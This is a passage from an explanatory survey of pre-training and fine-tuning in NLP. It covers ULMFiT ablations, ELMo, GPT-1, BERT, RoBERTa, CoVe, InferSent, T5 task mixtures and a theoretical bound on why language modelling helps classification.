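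Gradual unfreezing, used only in the classification stage, trains just the last layer during the first pass through the labelled data. Each further pass adds the next layer down until the whole network is training. The top layer's weights are therefore no longer random when the lower layers start to change.

Using these techniques and averaging the predictions of a forward and a backward model, Howard and Ruder got a test error of 4.6 percent on IMDb with ULMFiT. The best earlier result was 5.9 percent, and CoVe, which McCann's group had pre-trained on translation, had 8.2 percent. ULMFiT also had the lowest error on the other five classification datasets that Howard and Ruder tried. Its lead on TREC-6 (3.6 percent against 3.9) was too small to be statistically significant with 500 test questions.

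### Which parts of the method mattered

Howard and Ruder tested the method on three datasets, removing one part at a time. The table gives the error rate, in percent, of a single forward model on held-out training examples. AG News is a set of news articles to sort into four topics.

| Version | TREC-6 (5,500 labelled examples) | IMDb (25,000) | AG News (120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.69 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
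| Without the Wikipedia stage | 10.67 | 5.63 | 5.52 |
| Without language modelling on the task's text | 6.38 | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With plain fine-tuning of the classifier | 6.86 | 6.87 | 5.81 |
| Classifier trained from scratch | 13.36 | 9.93 | 6.81 |

Plain fine-tuning, which trains all layers at once at a single learning rate, achieved 62 to 85 percent of the full method's improvement over training from scratch. The special techniques in the last stage produced the rest. Training only the new layers gave an error rate of 6.49 percent on IMDb but 16.09 percent on TREC-6. The TREC-6 result was worse than training from scratch because the classifier could not fit its training examples with the other layers frozen.

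Howard and Ruder also plotted the classification error during training. With plain fine-tuning on IMDb, the error was lowest after the first pass through the data and then rose. With ULMFiT, it stayed level or kept falling until late in training. They attribute the rise to overfitting and to the loss of pre-trained knowledge. The curves don't show how much each contributed, since both would raise the error. A direct test of forgetting would measure how well the fine-tuned network still predicted words.

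Forgetting remains a problem for much larger language models. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for one task after another, describes replay, which mixes earlier data into the new training, as a particularly practical remedy. Ramachandran and colleagues did something similar with their language-modelling loss. But outsiders often cannot replay the original text, because the pre-training data of most modern models is partly or wholly proprietary, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes. That paper instead adjusts the learning rate according to the loss, to avoid the most damaging updates early in fine-tuning.

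In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to find where forgetting happens. They traced it mainly to the output vectors of tokens that rarely occur in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven of eight tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters; training was unstable in the eighth. These models continue to predict words, but a ULMFiT classifier discards its word-predicting layer, so its forgetting must happen in the layers below.

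### What 100 labels could do

According to the abstract of the ULMFiT paper, the method matched the performance of training from scratch on 100 times more data with only 100 labelled examples. This result is for IMDb and also required 50,000 unlabelled reviews for the second stage, as Howard and Ruder explain in their introduction for general readers, *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018). The table shows the two cases separately.

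| Text used in the second stage | IMDb: labels needed from scratch to match 100 with ULMFiT | AG News: labels needed from scratch to match 100 with ULMFiT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 labelled examples | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Unlabelled examples as well (50,000 for IMDb, 100,000 for AG News) | 10,000 | 5,000 |

General pre-training on Wikipedia therefore reduced the number of labels needed by 90 to 95 percent, and adding unlabelled text from the task reduced it further. Such text is often available, because an organisation that wants to sort its emails or customer reviews usually has many more of them than it has labelled.

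An independent test in Dutch found a similar benefit. In *The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets*, van der Burgh and Verberne (2019) pre-trained a network on 92 million tokens of Dutch Wikipedia, then continued training it on 105,000 Dutch book reviews. They then trained classifiers on random samples of 100 to 1,600 labelled reviews, with ten samples of each size. With 1,600 labels, all ten classifiers were at least 89.54 percent accurate. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier often recommended for small datasets, reached 89.16 percent with 15,000 labels. With only 100 labels, accuracy varied widely between samples. The test also lacked a neural network trained from scratch, so it isolates the effect of pre-training less precisely than Howard and Ruder's comparison.

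### How the benefit changes with the number of labels

The Wikipedia stage nearly halved the error on TREC-6, from 10.67 to 5.69 percent. It removed 11 percent of the error on IMDb and under 3 percent on AG News, where the error fell from 5.52 to 5.38 percent. The gain on AG News is about 17 of the 12,000 held-out articles, which could easily be chance. The gain was largest on the dataset with the fewest labels, as expected if pre-training makes up for missing labels.

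But the three datasets also differ in how much text they contain. TREC-6 has only short questions, which give a language model little to learn from, while IMDb has tens of thousands of long reviews. On IMDb, leaving out the second stage of training, on the reviews, did more harm than leaving out Wikipedia. On TREC-6, leaving out Wikipedia did more harm. Wikipedia may have helped so much there because TREC-6 has little raw text as well as few labels.

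A later experiment kept the task fixed and varied the number of labels, up to several million. In *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020) trained models to predict the star ratings of Yelp and Amazon reviews. They compared the larger version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model pre-trained to fill in hidden words, with LSTMs that started from random weights. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa and a four-layer LSTM.

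| Reviews | Share of the data used for training | RoBERTa | LSTM from scratch | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (6.7 million) | 1% | 76.43 | 67.36 | 9.1 |
| Yelp (6.7 million) | 90% | 78.85 | 76.37 | 2.5 |
| Amazon electronics (18.6 million) | 1% | 77.49 | 72.79 | 4.7 |
| Amazon electronics (18.6 million) | 90% | 79.07 | 77.76 | 1.3 |

The benefit shrank with more labeled data but did not disappear. The abstract reports a remaining gap of under one point. LSTMs came that close only on the Amazon reviews, and those that did used RoBERTa's word vectors, so they were partly pre-trained too. RoBERTa also has a different design and many more parameters, so pre-training may not account for the whole difference.

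This evidence suggests that pre-training is most valuable for tasks with hundreds or thousands of labels, and most annotated datasets of the time were that size. With millions of labels, the choice can depend on the cost of collecting them and of running the model. The LSTMs ran at least 20 times as fast as even the smaller version of RoBERTa, and Wang, Khabsa and Ma suggest that a company that can get labels cheaply might reasonably collect more of them and use an LSTM.

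## GPT-1 and BERT: one pre-trained Transformer for many tasks

ULMFiT only classified texts. Many other tasks require labeling every word or finding the exact words in a paragraph that answer a question. In 2018, three language models extended pre-training to such tasks. ELMo was still an LSTM, while OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT used the Transformer, a newer kind of network.

### ELMo: word vectors that depend on the sentence

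ELMo combines two LSTM language models. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained the two together on about 30 million sentences. For every word, the network produces a vector h₀ that depends only on the spelling, and two more, h₁ and h₂, from LSTM layers that process the whole sentence. ELMo mixes the three:

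ELMo vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The shares s add up to 1, and training fits them and the scale γ separately for each task, while the language model stays frozen. A researcher attaches the ELMo vector to the ordinary word vector at the input of an existing system and trains that system on labelled data as before.

ELMo separates the senses of a word. The nearest neighbours of GloVe's single vector for "play" include "game", "played" and "football". With ELMo, the nearest match for "play" in a sentence about baseball was "play" in another sentence about sport, and the nearest match for a Broadway "play" was in a sentence about actors. ELMo's second layer was better for telling word senses apart and its first for tagging parts of speech, which is a reason to set the mixture of layers separately for each task.

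Peters and colleagues added ELMo to systems for six tasks and set a new record on each. The systems already used word vectors, so these gains are in addition to those from word vectors.

| Task | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| Named entities | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
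| Finding mentions of the same thing | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
| Sentiment in five classes | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |

The role-labelling system also learned faster with ELMo. Without it, the system reached its best score after 486 passes through the labelled data; with it, the system exceeded that score by the tenth pass. Training with ELMo on 1 percent of the labels worked about as well as training without it on 10 percent. But every task still had its own network above the ELMo vectors, such as an eight-layer LSTM for role labelling, with weights that all started at random.

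### What the Transformer changed

An LSTM has to finish word 240 of a review before it can start on word 241, however many chips are available. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed this restriction with the Transformer, a network designed for translation. In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and another token's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, measures how relevant the second token is to the first. A formula turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. During training, this operation, called attention, can run on all tokens at once, and information can travel from word 1 to word 241 in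 one step, where an LSTM needs 240. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of query–key pairs. The larger translation model still needed only three and a half days of training on eight GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel), and it beat the best earlier English-to-German score by more than two BLEU points.

### GPT-1: every task as a sequence of tokens

In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues applied the Transformer to pre-training in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Their model, GPT-1, has 12 layers and about 117 million parameters. In 100 passes through BooksCorpus, it learned to predict the next token from up to 512 tokens of context. Radford and colleagues chose books for their long continuous passages. ELMo's corpus was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one sentence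 leads to the next. According to OpenAI, pre-training took a month on eight GPUs, and it released the model so that others could skip this step.

For fine-tuning, GPT-1 needs only a new output layer and a few marker tokens. Instead of designing a network for each task, Radford and colleagues rewrote the task's examples as sequences of tokens:

- **Inference.** The two sentences go into one sequence with a delimiter between them. One example pairs "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" with "A man is driving down a lonely road", and the right label is "contradiction".
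- **Paraphrase.** The order of the sentences should not matter, so the model processes both orders and adds the two final vectors.
- **Multiple choice.** Each possible answer gets its own sequence. For a question about why a man broke his toe, one sequence ends with a hole in his sock and the other with a hammer dropped on his foot. The model scores each sequence, and the highest score wins.

GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 datasets. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.6 percent for the best earlier system, and correctly answered 59.0 percent of questions from English exams for Chinese school students, compared with 53.3 percent. It scored below earlier systems on sentiment analysis and on two of the smallest datasets, RTE and MRPC.

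### GPT-1 without pre-training

Radford and colleagues also trained the same Transformer from scratch on each task's labelled data. The scores below are accuracies, F1 scores or correlations multiplied by 100, depending on the task.

| Task | Labelled examples | From scratch | Pre-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 2.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 2.9 |
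| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 5,700 | 30.9 | 82.0 | 51.1 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 18.9 | 45.4 | 26.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 7.3 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 16.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 363,000 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 4.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 6.1 |
| **Average** | | 59.9 | 74.7 | 14.8 |

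Pre-training helped on all eight tasks, even those with hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. The two largest and two smallest gains were all on small datasets, so dataset size alone does not predict the benefit. On RTE, even the pre-trained model did little better than guessing.

The experiment measures how much this network depended on pre-training, so the average gain of 14.8 points probably overstates pre-training's advantage over a sensible alternative. Few researchers would train a network with 117 million parameters from scratch on 2,500 examples, and a smaller one might have done better.

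Pre-training also mattered more than the choice of network. Replacing the Transformer with a pre-trained LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, to 69.1, while removing pre-training lowered it by 14.8. The LSTM had only one layer, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) compared several kinds of pre-trained language model as frozen inputs, as in ELMo, and LSTMs did best on all four tasks. So the Transformer did not automatically produce better word representations, though it was easier to train on many chips.

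Radford and colleagues also varied how many pre-trained layers they transferred. Transferring the word vectors alone helped, and each further layer helped more, with a gain of up to 9 points on MNLI from transferring all of them. During fine-tuning, they kept training the model on next-word prediction, as Ramachandran's group had done to prevent forgetting. This helped on the larger datasets but not the smaller ones, and the average score was slightly higher without it, at 75.0.

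GPT-1 could do some tasks even before fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues added the word "very" after sentences from film reviews and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The more probable word matched the sentence's sentiment about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI pursued this ability with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### BERT: predicting hidden words from both sides

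In GPT-1, a token's vector depends only on the tokens to its left. In "the seal on the envelope", the vector for "seal" therefore cannot reflect the word "envelope". Simply giving every token access to both sides would ruin next-word prediction, because the answer would be part of the input. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid some of the words instead. Their example is the sentence "my dog is hairy":

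1. The training program picks 15 percent of the tokens at random. Suppose that it picks "hairy".
2. In 80 percent of cases it replaces the word with a special mask token, which leaves "my dog is" and a blank. In 10 percent it substitutes a random word, as in "my dog is apple", and in the other 10 percent it leaves the word alone.
3. The Transformer processes the whole sequence, with each token able to draw on all the others, and computes a probability for each of 30,000 vocabulary entries in the fourth position.
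4. The loss depends only on the probability of "hairy". The three words that the program did not pick add nothing to it.

If the program picks "dog" from "my dog is hairy", BERT can use both "my" and "is hairy" to predict it, while a left-to-right model like GPT-1 would have only "my".

The random and unchanged words are included because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. Since any word might be wrong, the network must keep a useful vector for every position. Including these words made almost no difference when Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, but it raised the named-entity recognition score from 94.0 to 94.9 when they used BERT's vectors as frozen inputs.

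Masking also gives the model fewer predictions to learn from. A 512-token passage provides about 77, while a left-to-right model gets one from nearly every token. BERT's second pre-training task was to decide whether one passage followed another in the original text or came from elsewhere in the corpus.

Devlin and colleagues trained two sizes of BERT on BooksCorpus and Wikipedia, making about 40 passes through the text. Training each model took four days, on 16 of Google's TPU chips for the one with 110 million parameters and on 64 for the one with 340 million. On eight GLUE tasks, the larger model averaged 82.1 and the smaller 79.6, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1 and 71.0 for an LSTM system with ELMo. The larger BERT also beat the earlier records on RTE and MRPC, which GPT-1 had not done. To answer SQuAD questions, BERT needs only two new vectors, which score each word as the possible start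 or end of the answer. A single model first trained on another set of questions reached an F1 score of 91.8, slightly above the human score of 91.2.

### Masked against left-to-right prediction

The smaller BERT is about the size of GPT-1, but it trained on four times as much text and in larger batches. To isolate the effect of masking, Devlin and colleagues pre-trained the same network on the same text in different ways. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks.

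| Pre-training | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words and next passage | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, with a new two-direction LSTM added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Masking raised scores by 9 to 10 points on MRPC and SQuAD but by less than 2 on the other three tasks. Part of the SQuAD gap arose because the left-to-right model had to predict whether a word starts the answer without access to the words after it. Adding an LSTM that runs in both directions supplied that context and reduced the gap to 3 points.

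Masked training makes fewer predictions per passage than left-to-right training, and it improved a little more slowly, but its accuracy on MNLI was higher almost from the start.

### A larger model for 3,600 labels

Devlin and colleagues then varied BERT's size while keeping the training procedure the same. They fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the accuracy on held-out examples. MRPC, with 3,600 labelled examples by their count, was the smallest dataset they used. The table shows five of the six models. Width is the number of values in each token's vector. Perplexity is measured on masked words in held-out text, and lower is better.

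| Layers | Width | Perplexity | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 (110 million parameters) | 768 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 (340 million parameters) | 1,024 | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Every increase in model size improved every score. The largest model has about 94,000 parameters for each MRPC example, so it would normally be expected to overfit and do worse than the smaller ones. In Collobert and Weston's 2008 test, by contrast, pre-training only stopped the error from rising as the word vectors grew longer.

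The last step, from 110 to 340 million parameters, added only 1.1 points on MRPC. On the GLUE test sets, the larger BERT scored higher on all four tasks with fewer than 10,000 labeled examples, gaining 8.4 points on CoLA and 3.7 on RTE, but only 0.7 on STS-B and 0.4 on MRPC. Fine-tuning the larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so for GLUE Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it several times and kept the version that did best on held-out data.

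Earlier work had found mixed benefits from enlarging frozen language models. Devlin and colleagues suggest that larger models help when fine-tuned because fine-tuning adds so few new parameters. With two possible labels, the larger BERT's new output layer has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights, and only these start with random values. Fine-tuning also adjusts the other 340 million, and researchers went on to study why this does not cause overfitting.

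This result changed how researchers could choose a model's size. Before, someone with 3,600 labeled examples needed a network small enough to train on those alone. Now the labeled examples were needed only to adapt a network that had already learned from billions of words, so its size could depend on the raw text and computing power available for pre-training. Devlin and colleagues specify that the model must be "sufficiently pre-trained". The expense of a very large model also became easier to justify, because the same model could be used for one task with 2,500 labeled examples and another with 393,000.

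### Why other researchers adopted it

Google released BERT's code and trained weights. Anyone could start from these and reproduce the paper's results in at most an hour on one cloud TPU or a few hours on a GPU. The Gradient had predicted in 2018, before BERT appeared, that within a year practitioners would probably download pre-trained language models instead of word vectors.

Shared benchmarks made the gains easy to see. The best overall GLUE score was 68.9 before GPT-1, which raised it to 72.8. BERT reached 80.5, and by July 2019 the leading score was 88.5. A common architecture also let improvements spread between tasks. A better network for role labelling had been of little use for question answering, but a better pre-trained model could help with both, and switching to it required little more than loading a different file. Google began using BERT for English-language searches in the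 United States in October 2019, and a year later was using it for almost every English query.

### RoBERTa: the same model, trained for longer

RoBERTa, which scored 88.5 on GLUE, has nearly the same design as the larger BERT and also learns by predicting masked words. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) mainly changed how long the model trained and on how much text, and concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

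| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (340 million parameters) | 16 GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 800 million | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

The largest improvement, 2.4 points on MNLI, came without any new text, from processing about three times as many sequences, using larger batches, and making other changes to the procedure. Training on ten times as much text then added 0.3 points, and training five times as long on that text added another 0.9. The extra text was also more varied, so its small benefit could come from its variety as well as its size. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting, and Liu and colleagues expected more training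 to help.

They also dropped BERT's next-passage task and found that scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Devlin and colleagues had found that scores fell, possibly because they removed the task but still trained on pairs of passages. Such details could matter as much as the pre-training task itself. Changing the training procedure while keeping the original text improved MNLI scores more than Devlin and colleagues had by replacing left-to-right prediction with masking.

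### BERT-style models since then

Most large language models today predict from left to right. A masked model is poorly suited to writing because it has learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides, and a text in progress has nothing on the right. BERT-style models, or encoders, are still used for classification and for retrieval (finding the documents that match a query). *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of encoders and left-to-right models trained with the same recipe. On MNLI, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a left-to-right model with 1 billion, but left-to-right models were better at generating text.

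In more recent experiments, the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to train with left-to-right prediction first and then switch to masking. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned them more than 15,000 times. Masked prediction generally gave better final results, especially for question answering, which agrees with the 2018 comparison. But left-to-right prediction gave better results early in training, and it matched or beat masking at labelling individual words.

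Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that a finished left-to-right model is a better starting point for an encoder than a finished masked model, if both then get the same additional masked training. In *Seq vs Seq*, however, converted left-to-right models did worse than encoders trained with masking throughout. The *Seq vs Seq* models were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens before conversion, compared with 100 billion for those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, so the length of the first stage may explain the disagreement.

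In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) also combined masking with left-to-right prediction to adapt ModernBERT, an updated BERT design, to biomedical text. Switching temporarily to left-to-right prediction improved results by 0.3 to 0.8 points on English tasks and 1.2 to 2.8 points on French ones, compared with masking alone with the same data and computation.

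## Pre-training on labelled tasks instead: translation, inference and multi-task mixtures

The language models of 2018 learned from raw text. Computer vision researchers, by contrast, had long pre-trained networks on ImageNet's labelled images and then reused most of the layers for other tasks, such as captioning images or answering questions about them. In 2017, two groups proposed labelled tasks that might serve the same purpose for language.

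### Translation and inference

McCann and colleagues chose translation because a network has to preserve nearly all of a sentence's meaning to translate it, and because translated text is more plentiful than labelled data for most other tasks. They trained an English-to-German translator and kept the part that processes the English sentence, a bidirectional LSTM. They froze this LSTM and fed its output, which they called CoVe, to networks for other tasks. These networks received each word as its GloVe vector of 300 numbers plus 600 numbers from the LSTM, which depended on the rest of the sentence. ELMo used a similar arrangement a year later, with a language model in place of the translator.

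The benefit grew with the amount of translated text. Across seven tasks, CoVe raised the average score by 0.1 points when the translator had trained on 30,000 sentence pairs from image captions, by 0.8 with 210,000 pairs from recorded talks, and by 1.5 with 7 million pairs from news, official documents and the web. The larger collections were also more varied, so size may not be the only reason for the larger gains.

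In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), Conneau, Kiela and colleagues used inference instead. They trained their encoder, InferSent, on SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. An LSTM turns each sentence into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A classifier then predicts the label from the two vectors, u and v, their difference |u − v| and their product, both computed number by number. The classifier receives no other information about the sentences, so the vectors must contain everything it needs to compare them. For a new task, they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors.

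SkipThought was an encoder trained on 64 million sentences from books to predict neighbouring sentences. Its best version took a month to train, while InferSent took less than a day on one GPU. InferSent was more accurate on film reviews (79.9 percent against 79.4) and product reviews (84.6 against 83.1), but less accurate at separating subjective sentences from objective ones. *e-SNLI* (2018) describes these results as encouraging the idea that supervision can help more than a larger unlabelled dataset.

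But InferSent also depended on unlabelled text. Like CoVe, it started from GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages. Conneau and colleagues tested the same LSTM with random weights on top of those vectors, and it scored 77.5 percent on film reviews and 81.3 on product reviews. The original SkipThought model scored lower, at 76.5 and 80.1. Training on SNLI added only two to three points to the random LSTM's scores.

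They also found signs that a network can specialise too much in its labelled task. An encoder that used attention to pick out important words scored 4.3 points higher on SNLI than an LSTM that averaged its hidden states, but a point lower on the other tasks.

### Language modelling against labelled tasks

In 2018, ULMFiT beat CoVe on IMDb and also on TREC-6, where Howard and Ruder report an error of 3.6 percent against CoVe's 4.2. ULMFiT was pre-trained on Wikipedia articles totalling 103 million words, while the English side of CoVe's 7 million sentence pairs would come to 140 million at 20 words per sentence. More importantly, nobody had to translate the Wikipedia articles.

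The comparison also doesn't isolate the pre-training task, because ULMFiT fine-tuned its whole network while CoVe stayed frozen. Howard and Ruder credit language modelling with another advantage, that a model can easily be adapted to a task's own text, as ULMFiT was to film reviews. Adapting a translation model in the same way would require translated reviews.

In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) made a more controlled comparison. They trained the same two-layer LSTM on 19 tasks and combinations of tasks, froze it each time, and trained a small network on top for each of the nine GLUE tasks. The table shows some of the results on held-out data. The last column, calculated from their scores, leaves out CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

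| Pre-training task | Training examples | Average of nine tasks | CoLA | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 68.2 | 16.9 | 74.6 |
| Language modelling | 30 million | 70.4 | 30.7 | 75.3 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | 69.1 | 16.7 | 75.6 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 4 million | 68.7 | 16.0 | 75.3 |
| English-to-German translation | 3.4 million | 68.1 | 16.7 | 74.6 |
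| Predicting replies on Reddit | 18 million | 66.9 | 15.3 | 73.3 |
| All tasks together | | 70.4 | 33.2 | 75.1 |

Language modelling had the best average of any single task, but its lead over inference came entirely from CoLA, which tests grammar. Language modelling should help most there, because judging grammar is close to judging which word can come next. On the other eight tasks, inference was 0.3 points ahead, which is too little to count as a difference because scores varied by about 0.4 points when Wang and colleagues repeated the run with random weights.

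MNLI achieved this with far fewer examples, so a labelled example of inference helped more than a raw sentence. But the whole dataset contained only 393,000 examples, while it is easy to collect more raw sentences for language modelling. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training data, language modelling and translation showed the most promising combination of steady improvement and high scores.

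All these differences are small, partly because even the random network used word representations that ELMo had learned from raw text. The small task networks could also use those representations directly, bypassing the LSTM.

Labelled tasks were more useful as an addition to language modelling than as a replacement for it. On GLUE's hidden test sets, the encoder trained on all the tasks averaged 68.5, and the one trained on language modelling alone averaged 66.5. Wang and colleagues also gave the smaller BERT an extra stage of training between pre-training and fine-tuning. Using MNLI for this stage raised the average from 78.8 to 79.6. The whole gain came from RTE, a similar inference task with only 2,500 labels, where accuracy rose from 69.7 to 76.9 percent. Using English-to-German translation instead lowered the average to 73.9. Wang and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, because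 translation is so different from what BERT had learned.

### Labelled, unlabelled and mixed pre-training in T5

These experiments mostly used small or frozen networks. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, repeated the comparison with T5, a Transformer that they fine-tuned in full. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so one batch can contain film reviews to classify, sentences to translate and web pages with hidden words to fill in.

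If the program picked examples purely in proportion to the size of each dataset, nearly all of them would be web text. Raffel and colleagues therefore capped the size that counts. With e(m) examples in dataset m and a cap K, the share of training examples from that dataset is

share(m) = min(e(m), K) / Σ min(e(n), K)

where the sum runs over all the datasets. At K = 524,288, the web text counts as 524,288 examples, the 393,000 pairs of MNLI count in full, and T5 processes about 142 passages of web text for every example from MRPC, which has only 3,700.

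The table compares 220-million-parameter versions of T5. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE, SQuAD is scored by exact match, and the translation scores are BLEU.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then fine-tuning | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 26.98 | 39.82 |
| Web text and labelled tasks together, no fine-tuning | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 25.21 | 36.30 |
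| The same mixture, then fine-tuning | 83.11 | 71.03 | 80.26 | 27.08 | 39.80 |
| The mixture without the target task, then fine-tuning | 81.98 | 71.68 | 79.97 | 26.93 | 39.79 |
| Labelled tasks only, then fine-tuning | 79.93 | 65.36 | 77.38 | 26.81 | 40.13 |

T5 scored 3.4 points lower on GLUE and 6.0 lower on SuperGLUE when it was pre-trained only on labelled tasks than when it was pre-trained on unannotated web text. It did almost as well on translation into German and slightly better on translation into French. Web text added less on translation because it was all in English and the translation datasets have millions of examples. Adding the labelled tasks to web text made little difference once T5 was fine-tuned.

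Raffel and colleagues used the mixture for their final models anyway, since it worked as well and let them track scores on labelled tasks throughout pre-training. They expected larger models to overfit the small labelled datasets, so they reduced the labelled share of the mixture as the models grew. They did this by counting the web text as 710,000 examples for the 60-million-parameter model and as 133 million for the 11-billion-parameter model.

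### Why predicting words helps with classification

A language model can classify a film review by predicting what comes next, as GPT-1 did when it chose between "positive" and "negative". Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) formalise this connection for models that predict the next word in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. After a favourable review, ":)" is more likely to follow than ":(", so comparing their probabilities would reveal the sentiment. Both probabilities are tiny, however, because the next word is usually one that starts a sentence, such as "The". Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes adjectives likely, and they reveal the sentiment better.

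Suppose an unfavourable review ends with these three words. A linear classifier multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. If the score is positive, the classifier predicts that the review is favourable. The numbers below are invented, and all other words have a weight of zero.

| Next word | Weight | True probability | Language model's probability |
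|---|---|---|---|
| good | +10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| great | +10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| boring | −10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| bad | −10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **Score** | | **−1.0** | **−0.6** |

Both scores are negative, so both give the right answer. The usual loss for such a classifier is max(0, 1 − label × score), where the label is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. The loss is 0 with the true probabilities and 0.4 with the model's, and the difference is due entirely to the model's errors.

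Saunshi and colleagues call a task "natural" if some set of weights, none larger than B in size, gives a small average loss τ when applied to the true probabilities. They then prove that a language model's probabilities can achieve

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here ε is how far the model's language-modelling loss lies above the lowest possible value. The number γ is 1 if the task's texts are distributed like the pre-training text, and smaller if they are only a small part of it. The proof has three steps:

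1. An error in the probabilities changes the task loss by no more than it changes the score.
2. In the worst case, all of the language model's errors fall on the task's texts, which makes the average squared error there up to 1/γ times as large as in the pre-training text.
3. For any text, the squared error in the score is at most 2B² times the excess language-modelling loss. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates differences in probability to differences in log-probability.

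The formula also shows why the added words help. If ":)" and ":(" differed in probability by only 0.0001, the weights would have to be about 10,000 to produce a score of 1, and B would be a thousand times larger than in the example.

Cutting ε to a quarter halves the second term, so a better language model has a better guarantee. But the guarantee is weak as a numerical prediction. With B = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the second term is 0.14. If film reviews made up a thousandth of the corpus, it could be 4.5, while a classifier that scores every review zero has a loss of just 1. Saunshi and colleagues point out that real errors are probably spread more evenly than this worst case assumes, and they prove a tighter version that accounts for the spread.

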